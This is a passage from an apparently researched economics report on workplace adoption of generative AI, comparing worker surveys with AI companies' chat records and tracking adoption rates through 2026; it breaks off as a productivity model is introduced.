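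Encouragement also improves predictions of who uses AI. Within each country, age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size together explain 16% to 19% of the variation between workers. Adding one question about encouragement raises this to 42% to 47%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 44% for a worker's identity, which concerns separate tasks, but they suggest that some of the apparent personal differences in the task survey are differences between employers.

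Encouragement could work by telling people that AI exists, showing them what it is good for or giving them time to experiment. The results give less support to the idea that ambitious workers seek out AI on their own when their employer rewards performance. Workers at firms that reward performance do use AI more, but the difference disappears once the researchers account for encouragement, tools and training.

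Bick and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational. The same person reports both the encouragement and the AI use, and someone who uses AI every day is more likely to notice a manager's email about it. Employers may also encourage AI mainly where it is useful or where staff already use it. The 37-point difference is therefore probably larger than the effect of encouragement itself.

Private use is another reason to doubt that employers explain all of the difference. In the same survey, 61% of American workers used AI outside work, compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. Demirer notes this gap, which employers don't directly control. Even if using AI at work makes people 50 points more likely to use it at home, as the task study estimates, the 11-point gap at work would account for only 5 or 6 points of the gaps at home, which range from 6 to 18 points.

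New technology has entered workplaces without employers' help before. Demirer recalls that in the early 1980s, office workers brought in personal computers without permission and expensed them as "paperweights and office supplies."

In late 2024, Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark from 11 occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful. Their 2026 paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reports that about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even where the employer offered no encouragement, tools or training, compared with 93% where it offered all three. Daily use was about 7% in the first group and 28% in the second.

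The Danish survey's 40% is much higher than the 10% in *Mind the Gap*, partly because the survey covers only occupations well suited to chatbots and counts anyone who has ever used one for work. Many people evidently try AI on their own initiative, but regular use is much more common where employers support it.

Differences between employers also can't fully explain why some workers use AI and others don't. In an earlier round of the Danish survey, from the winter of 2023–24, women were 22 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT. The gap was still 16 points among people at the same workplace with similar tasks (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024, *The Adoption of ChatGPT*). In *Mind the Gap*, the average difference between men and women was only 4 points. The surveys cover different countries and measure use differently, but the comparison suggests that a large gap between colleagues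 doesn't have to last.

### Do non-users simply not know what AI can do?

Some workers may avoid AI because they underestimate it. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this with an experiment in the earlier survey. They asked workers whether ChatGPT could halve the time needed for each of six tasks typical of their occupation. A randomly chosen group then saw their answers next to expert assessments, with a short explanation for each task. The control group saw only a summary of their own answers.

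The information moved workers' opinions about 15% of the way toward the experts' view, and more than half of this effect remained two weeks later. But the people who received it were no more likely to have used ChatGPT in those two weeks.

This is weaker evidence against the role of information than it first appears, because the experiment changed opinions only a little. In the control group, workers who rated ChatGPT more highly were only somewhat more likely to use it. If that relationship is causal, the change in opinion should have raised use by about 2 percentage points, even among workers whose initial opinions were as far below the experts' as possible. The margin of error was about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. Two weeks is also a short time for workers to change how they work.

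Even when workers believed that ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, they did not intend to use it in 50% to 60% of cases. The most common reasons they gave were that they needed training (43%) and that their employer restricted its use (35%). Fewer than 10% said they feared losing their job to the technology or becoming dependent on it.

The demand for training seems to conflict with the finding in *Mind the Gap* that training makes no difference. Workers with no strong wish to start using AI may say they need training because it is an easy answer. When the Danish researchers offered information sheets on using ChatGPT, 55% of workers signed up, but only 18% opened them. The timing of the Danish survey may also explain the conflict, since it took place a year after ChatGPT's release, when fewer people had tried it. Training may also come mostly from employers who encourage AI anyway,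 which makes its separate effect hard to measure.

### Will use deepen by itself?

If learning is the main reason for the differences, AI use should spread to more tasks without intervention. Bick and colleagues expect this to happen as workers gain experience. But people have to start using AI before they can learn from it. Much of the personal effect is the difference between users and non-users, so learning could lead current users to use AI for more tasks while many non-users still don't start. The comparison of newer and longer-term users also doesn't show whether people keep adding tasks after the first six months.

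In the same survey, average weekly hours of use among people who use AI for work were flat between November 2024 and May 2026, which doesn't fit the hypothesis well. New users may have pulled the average down while experienced users increased their hours, but the researchers would need to follow the same people over time to find out.

If the differences reflect lasting preferences, use should level off once the people who like AI have adopted it. Some of the others could still adopt it if better products offered gains large enough to outweigh their personal barriers. If non-users mainly lack information, use should grow as they hear from colleagues what AI can do. The Danish experiment suggests that hearing about AI is often not enough to get people to use it, at least in the short run.

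If employers matter most, the pace of adoption depends on their decisions. Use could stay low for years in a company that bans chatbots, then rise quickly when the company changes its policy. Raffaella Sadun, an economist at Harvard Business School, makes a similar argument in *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (Sadun, 2026). Firms don't know in advance where AI will be useful, and reorganizing work around it can provoke resistance from experts whose skills become less valuable. She therefore expects longer delays followed by sharper changes than standard models of technology adoption predict.

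The evidence best fits a mixture of these explanations. Existing users will probably find more uses for AI on their own, but many non-users may not start until their employer encourages or at least allows it. Bick and colleagues also see a role for employers, especially in clerical and administrative work, where use is furthest below what exposure scores predict. An employer could test whether encouragement increases use by encouraging AI use in randomly chosen teams and comparing their uptake with that of other teams.

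## Why do AI companies' chat records give a different picture?

A few general activities, such as editing text and looking up information, make up a much larger share of AI companies' chat records than of the AI use reported in the survey. Part of the difference is real, because each chatbot attracts different users. But much of it seems to come from how the companies sort conversations into O*NET tasks, usually without knowing the user's job.

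Bick and colleagues compare their results with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

### How the companies sort conversations

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, analyzed a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's Claude. Their program matched each whole conversation to one of O*NET's nearly 20,000 task statements. It chose a broad category of tasks, then narrower ones within it, until it reached a single statement. For their comparison, Bick and colleagues converted the results to O*NET's 332 task groups.

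The OpenAI study, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), used a language model to assign each individual message to one of the 332 task groups, with the ten preceding messages as context.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied about 100,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They separated what the user wanted to achieve from what the chatbot did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user's goal is to fix it, and the chatbot's action is to explain how. They then used a language model to identify which of the 332 task groups matched the user's goal and which matched the chatbot's action. The user's goal matched about three groups on average, and each counted for an equal share of the conversation. Bick and colleagues use the figures for users' goals.

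| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one chat | A whole conversation | One message | A whole conversation |
| Tasks assigned to each chat | One | One | Often several |
| O*NET level | Task statements | Task groups | Task groups |

### What does a chat share measure?

A task's chat share is the percentage of a company's chats that belong to that task. Bick and colleagues show that it depends on three quantities:

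*c_t* = *ω_t* × *a_t* × *n_t* ÷ *C*

Here *ω_t* is the task share, *a_t* is the task adoption rate, *n_t* is the number of chats it takes to help with the task once, and *C* is the total for all tasks, which makes the shares add up to 100%.

Suppose 500 workers answer customers' questions and 100 write software. In both groups, 40% use AI, and each user asks for help once a week. Help with a customer's question takes one message, while software help takes a conversation of five messages.

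| | Answering customers | Writing software |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who do the task | 500 | 100 |
| Adoption rate | 40% | 40% |
| Workers who use AI for it | 200 | 40 |
| Messages per week | 200 | 200 |
| Conversations per week | 200 | 40 |

A company that counts messages would give answering customers and writing software equal chat shares, although answering customers is five times as common. If it counted conversations instead, answering customers would get five times the share, although the two tasks have the same adoption rate.

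In its June report on Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat products, but a single prompt in Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programmers. A writer who switched from chat to Claude Code could therefore send far fewer messages while getting the same amount of help.

To compare the survey with chat records, Bick and colleagues calculate each task's share of the worker-task pairs in which people use AI. Maria, James and Priya have five such pairs between them, and one is for academic research, so research has a 20% share. Each pair counts once, however many messages it involves.

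Chat records leave out people who don't use AI, so each occupation's share of chats could be the same in a country where AI assists with 5% of work as in one where it assists with 50%.

### How far apart are the survey and the records?

Bick and colleagues compare the shares of AI use across the 332 task groups:

| Source | Largest task group | Its share | Share of the ten largest | Correlation with the survey | Rank correlation with the survey |
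|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Direct organizational operations | 4.1% | 22% | | |
| Anthropic | Design computer systems or applications | 16.7% | 46% | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI | Edit written materials or documents | 15.1% | 53% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft | Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 23.2% | 61% | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The companies' records also differ from one another. The correlation is 0.38 between OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.26 between OpenAI and Microsoft, and 0.08 between Anthropic and Microsoft.

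These correlations depend heavily on a few very large task groups. In each comparison with the survey, one task group accounts for 50% to 64% of the disagreement, measured by squared differences. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they use only the order of the task groups, not the size of their shares. They are higher in every case, ranging from 0.62 to 0.69 between the companies.

Task groups therefore rank in a moderately similar order of AI use across the sources, but the largest groups' shares of total use differ. Bick and colleagues emphasize the low correlations and show the rank correlations only in a chart, which makes the disagreement look greater than it is.

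By rank, though, each company's records are closer to the other companies' records than to the survey. This suggests that differences between chatbots aren't the only problem, and that sorting chat text gives systematically different results from asking workers about their tasks.

### Why do the records favor generic tasks?

Editing is the clearest example. It makes up 15.1% of the OpenAI messages but only 0.1% of AI use in the survey. Only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists this task group.

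Editing may take more messages than other tasks, but this can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If it were the only reason, each use of AI for editing would need at least 100 times as many messages as the average use.

Bick and colleagues offer a better explanation. Many O*NET tasks describe the purpose of the work, while a chat often shows only the activity. For example, O*NET counts a lawyer's editing as part of drafting legal documents. But if a lawyer pastes in a paragraph and asks for a shorter version, the message may not show that it comes from a contract, so the program files it under editing. It files similar requests from teachers, engineers and managers there too, so one category ends up containing work from many occupations.

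The pattern of disagreement suggests that a few generic categories in OpenAI's records absorb chats that belong in many specific ones. Compared with the survey, the records give too much weight to 96 task groups and too little to 219. The ten most overweighted groups account for 97% of the total excess, while the ten most underweighted account for only 67% of the total shortfall.

Arithmetic could contribute to this pattern but doesn't produce it alone. Shares must add up to 100%, so many small shortfalls can offset a few large excesses. But when Bick and colleagues compare the companies with one another, the differences are about equally concentrated in both directions.

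Designing computer systems is the largest task group in Anthropic's records. Its adoption rate in the survey is also high, so some of its large share probably reflects real demand from programmers rather than sorting errors.

People find the sorting difficult too. Tomlinson and colleagues asked people to label 195 conversations and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people was 0.51, and agreement between people and the program was 0.40. The researchers attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between O*NET's task groups and say many cases have no clear right answer. A more capable language model might therefore not improve the results much.

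Before the new study came out, Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) about a similar pattern. Educators' most common use of ChatGPT fell under "documenting/recording information" rather than teaching. Deming took this as a sign that professionals in different fields use the chatbot for similar tasks. The new study suggests that some of the similarity may come from how chats are sorted into categories, because a request about a lesson plan can look like a request about any other document.

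### Do broader categories help?

If the disagreement were only about which of two similar tasks a chat belongs to, it should disappear once both tasks are in the same category. Bick and colleagues test this by repeating the comparison with O*NET's broader activities:

| Comparison | 332 groups | 37 groups | 9 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
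| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

With broader categories, OpenAI's and Anthropic's records are close to each other and nearer to the survey. Confusion between similar tasks therefore explains a good part of the disagreement, but not all. Microsoft's records still differ from all the other sources. The correlations are less reliable than they look because, with only nine categories, one unusual category can change them a lot.

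Using broader categories removes the detail that makes task data useful, and it can't correct for differences in who uses each chatbot or what they use it for.

### Whose conversations are in the records?

Some conversations have nothing to do with work. Handa and colleagues note that a question about nutrition might come from a dietitian or from someone planning their own meals, but their method counts both under a dietitian's tasks. In *Learning curves* (March 2026), Anthropic classified 42% of conversations on Claude.ai as personal and another 12% as coursework.

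Microsoft's records come from a free consumer chatbot, so they probably include a lot of personal use too. This could help explain why gathering information makes up 23% of them.

The occupations in the records also differ from those in the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure the difference with a simple ratio:

*ψ* = an occupation's share of a platform's conversations ÷ its share of US employment

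Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude but 3.4% of employment, a ratio of about 9. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, a ratio of about 0.08. In Anthropic's data from businesses and developers, the computing share rises to 52%.

Yin and Ogut tested whether the choice of chat records affects research that uses them to measure exposure to AI. They calculated an exposure score in the same way from each of ten sets of records, which came from Copilot and from different versions and periods of Claude. They then estimated how each score relates to employment, keeping the rest of the analysis the same. Replacing Anthropic's consumer data with its business data reversed the direction of the estimated relationship every time.

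When the researchers adjusted the records to match each occupation's share of employment, the estimate based on Anthropic's data fell by 93% and the one based on Copilot data fell by 42%. Collecting more conversations would not solve the problem, because a larger sample of a company's users still represents only those users.

The ratio is also limited because it uses the occupation whose tasks a conversation resembles, not the user's actual job. If a manager asks Claude to write code, the conversation counts toward computing. The ratio therefore mixes differences in who uses Claude with differences in what they use it for, along with any errors in sorting conversations.

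Anthropic's June report shows how large this problem can be. The company surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their conversations. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. People in computing occupations were about 30% of respondents, close to computing's share of Claude use. The respondents aren't representative even of Claude users, since Anthropic left out infrequent ones. But the results suggest that Claude does have unusually many users in computing, and that its records are a poor guide to how many managers use it.

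### What do the records capture that the survey misses?

Chat records show what people typed, so they don't depend on memory or on what someone means by "regularly". They can also cover any task, while the survey asks about ten at most.

This matters most for generic work. The survey's 0.1% figure for editing covers only occupations where O*NET ranks editing among the most important tasks, so it doesn't mean that people rarely edit with AI. Earlier rounds of the survey covered basic activities instead, and writing ranked first, consistent with OpenAI's records.

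The large editing category in the chat records is useful for learning what people ask chatbots to do, but misleading for learning which occupations use AI. Bick and colleagues accept this distinction and suggest sorting chats by basic activity instead of by O*NET's detailed tasks.

The records are also much larger than the survey and can show changes from day to day. Anthropic found that conversations about taxes were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A quarterly survey could not detect this. But the records generally don't show what happened afterward, such as whether a worker used the answer.

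### Would newer records change the result?

Bick and colleagues use Anthropic data released in March 2025. After listing the data for all three companies, they write that no further updates have been released. They may mean only Microsoft's data, which they list last, but the statement is wrong for Anthropic. Yin and Ogut used five Anthropic releases with data up to February 2026, and the company published more in June.

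The survey answers date from August 2025 to May 2026, but the Claude and Copilot conversations are older, so some of the disagreement could reflect changes in AI use between the two periods. This is less of a concern for the OpenAI data, which come from a February 2026 release.

The newer Anthropic data suggest that use of Claude's consumer version has become more varied. The ten most common O*NET task statements accounted for 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. These figures can't be compared directly with the 46% in Bick and colleagues' analysis, which covers ten of 332 task groups rather than ten of nearly 20,000 statements.

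Computing is still the largest category, with 37% of conversations in Handa and colleagues' data and 35% in February 2026. Newer data might bring Anthropic's records somewhat closer to the survey, but a large gap would probably remain. Bick and colleagues explain in detail how they converted statements to task groups, so other researchers could check whether it does.

Part of the greater variety arises because programming has moved elsewhere. Anthropic reports that coding has shifted from its chat website to Claude Code, which splits a job into many smaller requests, and Anthropic's system can label each one as a separate task. The number of chats per use, *n_t*, then depends on the software's design as well as on what the worker needed. In June, Anthropic wrote that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI."

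### How does Google's study compare?

Bick and colleagues left out Google's records because the company had not published its data for individual tasks. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) found Gemini use in 68% of occupations, but in only 21% of tasks in the median occupation with any use.

Google's researchers first separated work from personal use, and only 14% of conversations were about work. Their software then summarized the work conversations, grouped similar ones and matched each group to an occupation and a task, using clues such as specialized tools and professional knowledge. These clues may help identify a mechanic asking about test results, but a request to shorten an email contains few of them. The researchers warn that working out job titles from text is inherently uncertain.

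Google calls AI use at work broad but "shallow", and Bick and colleagues describe it in almost the same way, but they mean different things. Google means that Gemini appears in few of an occupation's tasks, while Bick and colleagues mean that few of the people who do a given task use AI for it. If accountants had five tasks and every accountant used AI for the same one, use would be shallow by Google's measure, but the survey's adoption rate for that task would be 100%.

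Other chat records can be used to measure depth in Google's sense:

| Source | Occupations with AI use in at least about three quarters of their tasks |
|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues (Claude) | 4% |
| Iscenko and colleagues (Gemini) | 3% |
| WildChat | 0.4% |

The last figure comes from *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which uses WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

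These percentages depend partly on how many conversations are analyzed. Handa and colleagues count a task only if it appears in at least 15 conversations from five or more accounts. A task that makes up one in every 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million conversations, too few to count. In ten million, it would appear about 100 times and probably count. The occupation would then seem to use AI more deeply, even though nobody had changed how they work. The survey's 20% threshold doesn't have this problem, because it is a share of workers rather than a fixed number of uses.

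### What happens when researchers know the user's job?

OpenAI has since studied messages from people whose occupations it knew. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 work-related messages from Americans in eight occupation groups, including engineering, finance, law and marketing. The users had stated their roles when signing up for ChatGPT Business, but the messages came from their individual accounts.

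The researchers matched each message to one O*NET task and compared it with the tasks O*NET associates with the user's occupation. They put tasks common to most of the occupation groups in a separate category, along with some others, such as editing, that they added by hand:

| Type of task | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Generic | 61.5% |
| Part of the user's occupation | 21.8% |
| Part of another occupation | 16.8% |

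Well over half of the messages were generic, meaning they concerned work common to so many occupations that assigning it to one would be misleading. This supports the criticism of earlier chat studies. But knowing someone's job doesn't reveal the purpose of each message. A lawyer's request to edit a paragraph counts as generic here, even if the paragraph is from a contract.

Chin and Richmond put more emphasis on the last row of the table. Of the messages that weren't generic, 43.5% concerned tasks from another occupation. They see this as a sign that AI may be broadening people's jobs. For example, people outside finance often asked for help calculating financial data, and people outside engineering asked for help with computer problems.

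Some of this may be ordinary work that O*NET lists under a different occupation. Salespeople calculated prices long before ChatGPT, and an economics professor who analyzes data is still doing research. Chin and Richmond acknowledge they can't tell how the same people would have divided their work without AI. The 43.5% therefore measures how often requests fall outside O*NET's job descriptions, not how much AI has changed those jobs.

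## How many American workers use generative AI, and is the share still rising?

Measuring the share of workers who use generative AI requires a survey, because AI companies' chat records leave out people who don't use it. In the RPS, the share who use it for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, then fell to 40.5% in August 2026. A fall this large is very unlikely to be sampling error, but Gallup found a small rise in the same month. Use at work probably kept growing in 2026, though more slowly than in 2025.

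### The survey's own series

Every quarter since August 2024, Bick and colleagues have asked workers whether they use generative AI for their jobs. The last row comes from Harvard University's tracker, and the changes use unrounded figures where these exist:

| Wave | % of workers using generative AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3 | |
| November 2024 | 31.0 | −2.3 |
| February 2025 | 32.7 | +1.7 |
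| May 2025 | 35.1 | +2.3 |
| August 2025 | 37.4 | +2.3 |
| November 2025 | 40.7 | +3.4 |
| February 2026 | 43.4 | +2.7 |
| May 2026 | 45.2 | +1.8 |
| August 2026 | 40.5 | −4.7 |

Older articles give a lower starting point. In September 2024, Bick and colleagues reported that 28% of workers had used generative AI the month before, but they have since revised that figure to 33.3%. The revision is about as large as their later correction for question order. Comparing the old 28% with the 45% for May 2026 gives a rise of 17 points, but the revised series rose by only 12.

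According to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, 39.2% of workers in May 2026 had used generative AI in the previous week, up from 28.2% in August 2024. Most people who say they use AI for their jobs do so fairly often.

The researchers also estimate the share of all work hours, including non-users' hours, that people spend using generative AI. It rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in May 2026, then fell to 5.3% in August. Dividing this share by the share of workers who use AI gives a rough average per user, which in a 40-hour week was about 5.6 hours in May and 5.2 hours in August. About two thirds of the fall in hours came from a drop in the number of users, and the rest came from less time per user.

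In their September column for Equitable Growth, Bick and colleagues wrote that adoption "keeps climbing", but the figures they cited end in May. The series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database, also ended in May as of its August update, so neither source showed the later decline. The tracker doesn't explain the decline, and its latest wave is from August.

Work use averaged 41.7% across the task study's four waves, so even if the lower August figure is accurate, the study's occupation and task rates are not badly out of date.

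### Could the fall be chance?

The task study's 13,920 workers, plus the 4% or so whom the researchers dropped, make about 3,600 per wave. If the August 2026 wave was about the same size, the standard error of the change since May is:

√(0.452 × 0.548 ÷ 3,600 + 0.405 × 0.595 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The fall of 4.7 points is four times as large. If the true rate had not changed, two random samples of this size would show a gap that big in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tries.

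Weighting increases the error. If it made each wave only as informative as an unweighted sample half the size, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and chance would still produce a difference this large only about once in 200 tries. The fall would lose statistical significance at the usual 5% level only if each wave were as informative as an unweighted sample of about 850 workers or fewer.

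The May figure may have been too high by chance, which would exaggerate the drop. But the August share is also 2.9 points below February's, about two and a half times the simple standard error. The earlier waves don't look especially noisy, since the share rose by 1.7 to 3.4 points every quarter between November 2024 and May 2026.

The calculation assumes random sampling, but the RPS recruits from paid online panels. Although the calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, it can't rule out a change in the kind of people on the panels or in how respondents understood the questions.

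### Season, panel and wording

The researchers don't adjust the series for the time of year, so summer could lower the share, for example if teachers on vacation say they don't use AI for their jobs. But the share rose by 2.3 percentage points between May and August 2025. Comparing each August with the previous one removes most seasonal effects, and by that measure use rose by 4.1 points in the first year and 3.1 in the second.

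Vacations could affect the figure for hours more, because it depends on what people did in the previous week. There is a faint sign of this in 2025. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports that time savings, also measured over the previous week, fell from 1.81% of work hours in May to 1.75% in August even though the number of users grew.

The fall in work use could also reflect a change in the panel, because the mix of companies that supply respondents may vary between waves, but the figures for overall use are some evidence against this. If the August respondents had been less keen on AI in general, they should also have reported less private use. The share of adults using AI for any purpose fell only from 62% to 60.8%, whereas a fall in proportion to work use would have been more than six points.

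One would expect a small drop if some people stopped reporting AI use at work but kept using it privately. About four in five people who use AI for work also use it outside work, so most of them would still count as users. The cause therefore probably involves people's jobs or the survey's questions about them.

Changes to a questionnaire can shift reported use by as much as it fell in August 2026. The correction for question order raised it by slightly more. But the tracker doesn't mention any new change. If different wording had only led occasional users to answer no, the remaining users should have spent more time with AI on average. They spent slightly less, which fits a real decline or summer vacations better.

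Reported use could also fall while actual use rose if workers were switching from chatbots to AI built into other software. But that shift would probably take years and slow the growth in reported use gradually, rather than cause a sudden fall after six quarters of growth.

### What other surveys found

Gallup surveys more than 20,000 employees at a time from a randomly recruited panel. It asks, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role" (EMARKETER, *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025*, 2025). The share who use AI at least a few times a year rose from 40% in the second quarter of 2025 to 45% that August (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). It was 46% in the fourth quarter and 50% in February 2026 (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*), then 52% in the second quarter of that year (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

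In August 2026, when the RPS figure fell, Gallup put the figure at 53%. Daily use also rose, from 15% to 16%, and use at least a few times a week rose from 30% to 32%. With samples of this size, chance can alter the change between two quarters by only about one point. If nearly 5% of American workers had stopped using AI, Gallup should have found a fall too.

Both surveys show that growth slowed in 2026. Gallup's figure rose by four points, then two, then one. In the RPS, the quarterly increases shrank from 3.4 points to 1.8 before the figure fell.

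A third survey from the summer of 2026 is closer to the RPS figure for May than to the one for August. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used Northeastern University's survey of 38,375 adults and found that 45% of workers use AI for their work at least once a month. A single estimate can't show a trend, but this one is higher than the August RPS figure even though it doesn't count less frequent users.

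The RPS has also differed from a similar survey before. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked members of Dynata, another online panel, the same question about work use. They found use reached about 30% in early 2025 and settled in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year, with a decline toward the end. They link the decline to a fall in Google searches for ChatGPT and Gemini. But the RPS recorded the fastest growth of its series in the last months of 2025.

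Two online panels can show opposite trends in use, which is a good reason not to rely on a single wave of either. Question order may explain part of the difference in level. Hartley and colleagues first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asking in that order lowered reported use in the RPS experiment.

Surveys of businesses have shown a similar drop. The share of large companies using AI to produce goods and services fell from about 15% in June 2025 to about 11% at the end of August, as Holmes reported in *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing*. By the end of that year, about 18% of all firms used AI, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery was real.

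Most likely, growth slowed in 2026 and something about the August wave made the RPS figure too low, though a real decline is possible. If the next wave returns to about 45%, August was probably an outlier. A second result near 40% would be much stronger evidence of a decline, although a lasting change in the panel or questionnaire could also produce it.

### Why do the counts differ so much?

Several other organizations have published figures on AI use. In *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, Chalfant (2026) reported results from the American Job Quality Study, a two-year project by Gallup and two partner organizations. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked adults about AI use for any purpose (Ipsos, *Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026). Pew Research Center covered daily chatbot use in *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*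 (2026). Fortune reported the latest Census Bureau figure for businesses in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* in December 2026.

| Survey | Who it covers | Period | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | Workers aged 18 to 64 | August 2026 | Generative AI for the job | 40.5% |
| Gallup | Employees | August 2026 | AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | Employees | August 2026 | AI daily | 16% |
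| American Job Quality Study | Employees | Published October 2026 | AI at least weekly | 28% |
| Lazer and colleagues | Workers | Summer 2026 | AI for work at least monthly | 45% |
| Hartley and colleagues | Workers aged 18 and over | End of 2025 | Generative AI for the job | Mid-to-high 30s |
| Ipsos | All adults | March 2026 | An AI service in the past week, for any purpose | 50% |
| Pew Research Center | All adults | February 2026 | AI chatbots daily, for any purpose | 24% |
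| Census Bureau business survey | Firms | Reported December 2026 | AI use by the business | About 25% |

Much of the variation comes from how often someone must use AI to be counted as a user. Gallup's 53% and 16% describe the same employees in the same month. The RPS question doesn't specify a frequency, but 87% of the people who said yes in May had used AI for work in the previous week, so respondents seem to take it to mean current, fairly regular use. Some occasional users may therefore say no in the RPS but count toward Gallup's 53%.

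Surveys of firms differ most from surveys of workers, because firm surveys count a small shop as much as a company with thousands of employees. Suppose an economy has nine firms with ten workers each and one firm with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff use it, then 10% of firms but 45.5% of workers use AI. Firm surveys can also miss employees who use a free chatbot without telling anyone, because the manager who answers for the firm may not know about it. A worker survey can count this use.

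Surveys of all adults include retired people, which lowers the share using AI, and private use, which raises it. In Pew's survey, 34% of people aged 30 to 49 used chatbots every day, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over. People over 65 should have only a small effect on surveys of workers, because relatively few workers are that old.

Asking about "AI" should give higher figures than asking about "generative AI", because "AI" also covers older technologies such as face recognition and fraud detection. Some people may use ChatGPT without knowing the term "generative AI", although the RPS reduces this problem by naming products.

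Random recruitment helps to avoid panels full of technology enthusiasts, but surveys that use it can still disagree. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which uses a randomly recruited panel, puts daily professional use at 23% in November 2025. Gallup's figure for daily use was 10% in August 2025 and 13% in February 2026. NORC polled only about 1,090 adults, but chance would normally explain a gap of a few points in a sample that size, not ten.

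Even a single organization's results may not be comparable over time. In Epoch AI's March poll, 16% of the adults who had used AI in the past week, or about 8% of all adults, had used it nearly every day. *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that Epoch AI shortened the scale for its October poll to end at "5 or more days". The new poll therefore can't show whether use on six or seven days a week has become more common.

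A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is that 40% to 45% of workers use generative AI with some regularity. Gallup's figure of about one employee in six is the better guide to daily use of any kind of AI at work.

### Has generative AI spread faster than the personal computer?

According to the Harvard University tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Bick, Blandin and Deming measure each technology from the launch of its first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC in August 1981 for personal computers and ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI.

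The share of American workers using generative AI at work reached 43.4% in February 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. If computers took three times as long to reach that share, they did so about ten years after the IBM PC's release, in the early 1990s. That date is approximate because the Current Population Survey asked about computer use at work only every few years.

In 2025 the researchers concluded more cautiously that generative AI had spread at work only as fast as the personal computer. Since then they have revised their 2024 figures upward, and AI use has kept growing quickly at a stage when computer adoption had slowed. The tracker still uses the 44% figure alongside August's 40.5%. The lower figure wouldn't change the conclusion much, because computers took most of a decade to reach even 40%.

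Different starting dates would change the result more. Apple and other companies were already selling personal computers in 1977, and counting from then would add four years to the computer's time and make generative AI about four times as fast. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and counting from that year would make generative AI less than twice as fast. Generative AI is faster either way, but the "three times" figure depends on treating the releases of ChatGPT and the IBM PC as equivalent events.

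Differences between the two surveys could also skew the comparison. The CPS asked about computers in general, so it may have counted people who worked at terminals connected to older office machines, which would overstate how fast the personal computer spread. The RPS would overstate how fast generative AI is spreading if its panel leans toward AI users.

Generative AI has spread quickly in large part because it costs little to start using. An employer in the 1980s had to buy a computer for each desk, often for thousands of dollars, and teach people to use it. Because computers and the internet are already widespread, most workers can now open a free chatbot on a computer or phone they already have.

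The comparison also leaves out how much of people's work involved each technology. Generative AI took up 5.3% of work hours in August 2026, but the researchers have no matching figure for computers in the 1980s.

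## What do the findings say about productivity and jobs?

Generative AI saved about 2.2% of all US work hours in May 2026, by workers' own estimates. The adoption rates help explain where that gain comes from and how it could grow. They are much less informative about jobs, because the study doesn't measure AI's effect on employment or wages.

### From adoption to productivity

In Bick and colleagues' economic model, every unit of work produces one unit of output before AI arrives. Anyone who uses AI for task *t* then produces 1 + *g_t*, where *g_t* is the productivity gain, while everyone else still produces 1. With task share *ω_t* and adoption rate *a_t*, output from the task is therefore *ω_t* × (1 + *a_t* × *g_t*). The task shares add up to 1, so the gain for the whole economy is:

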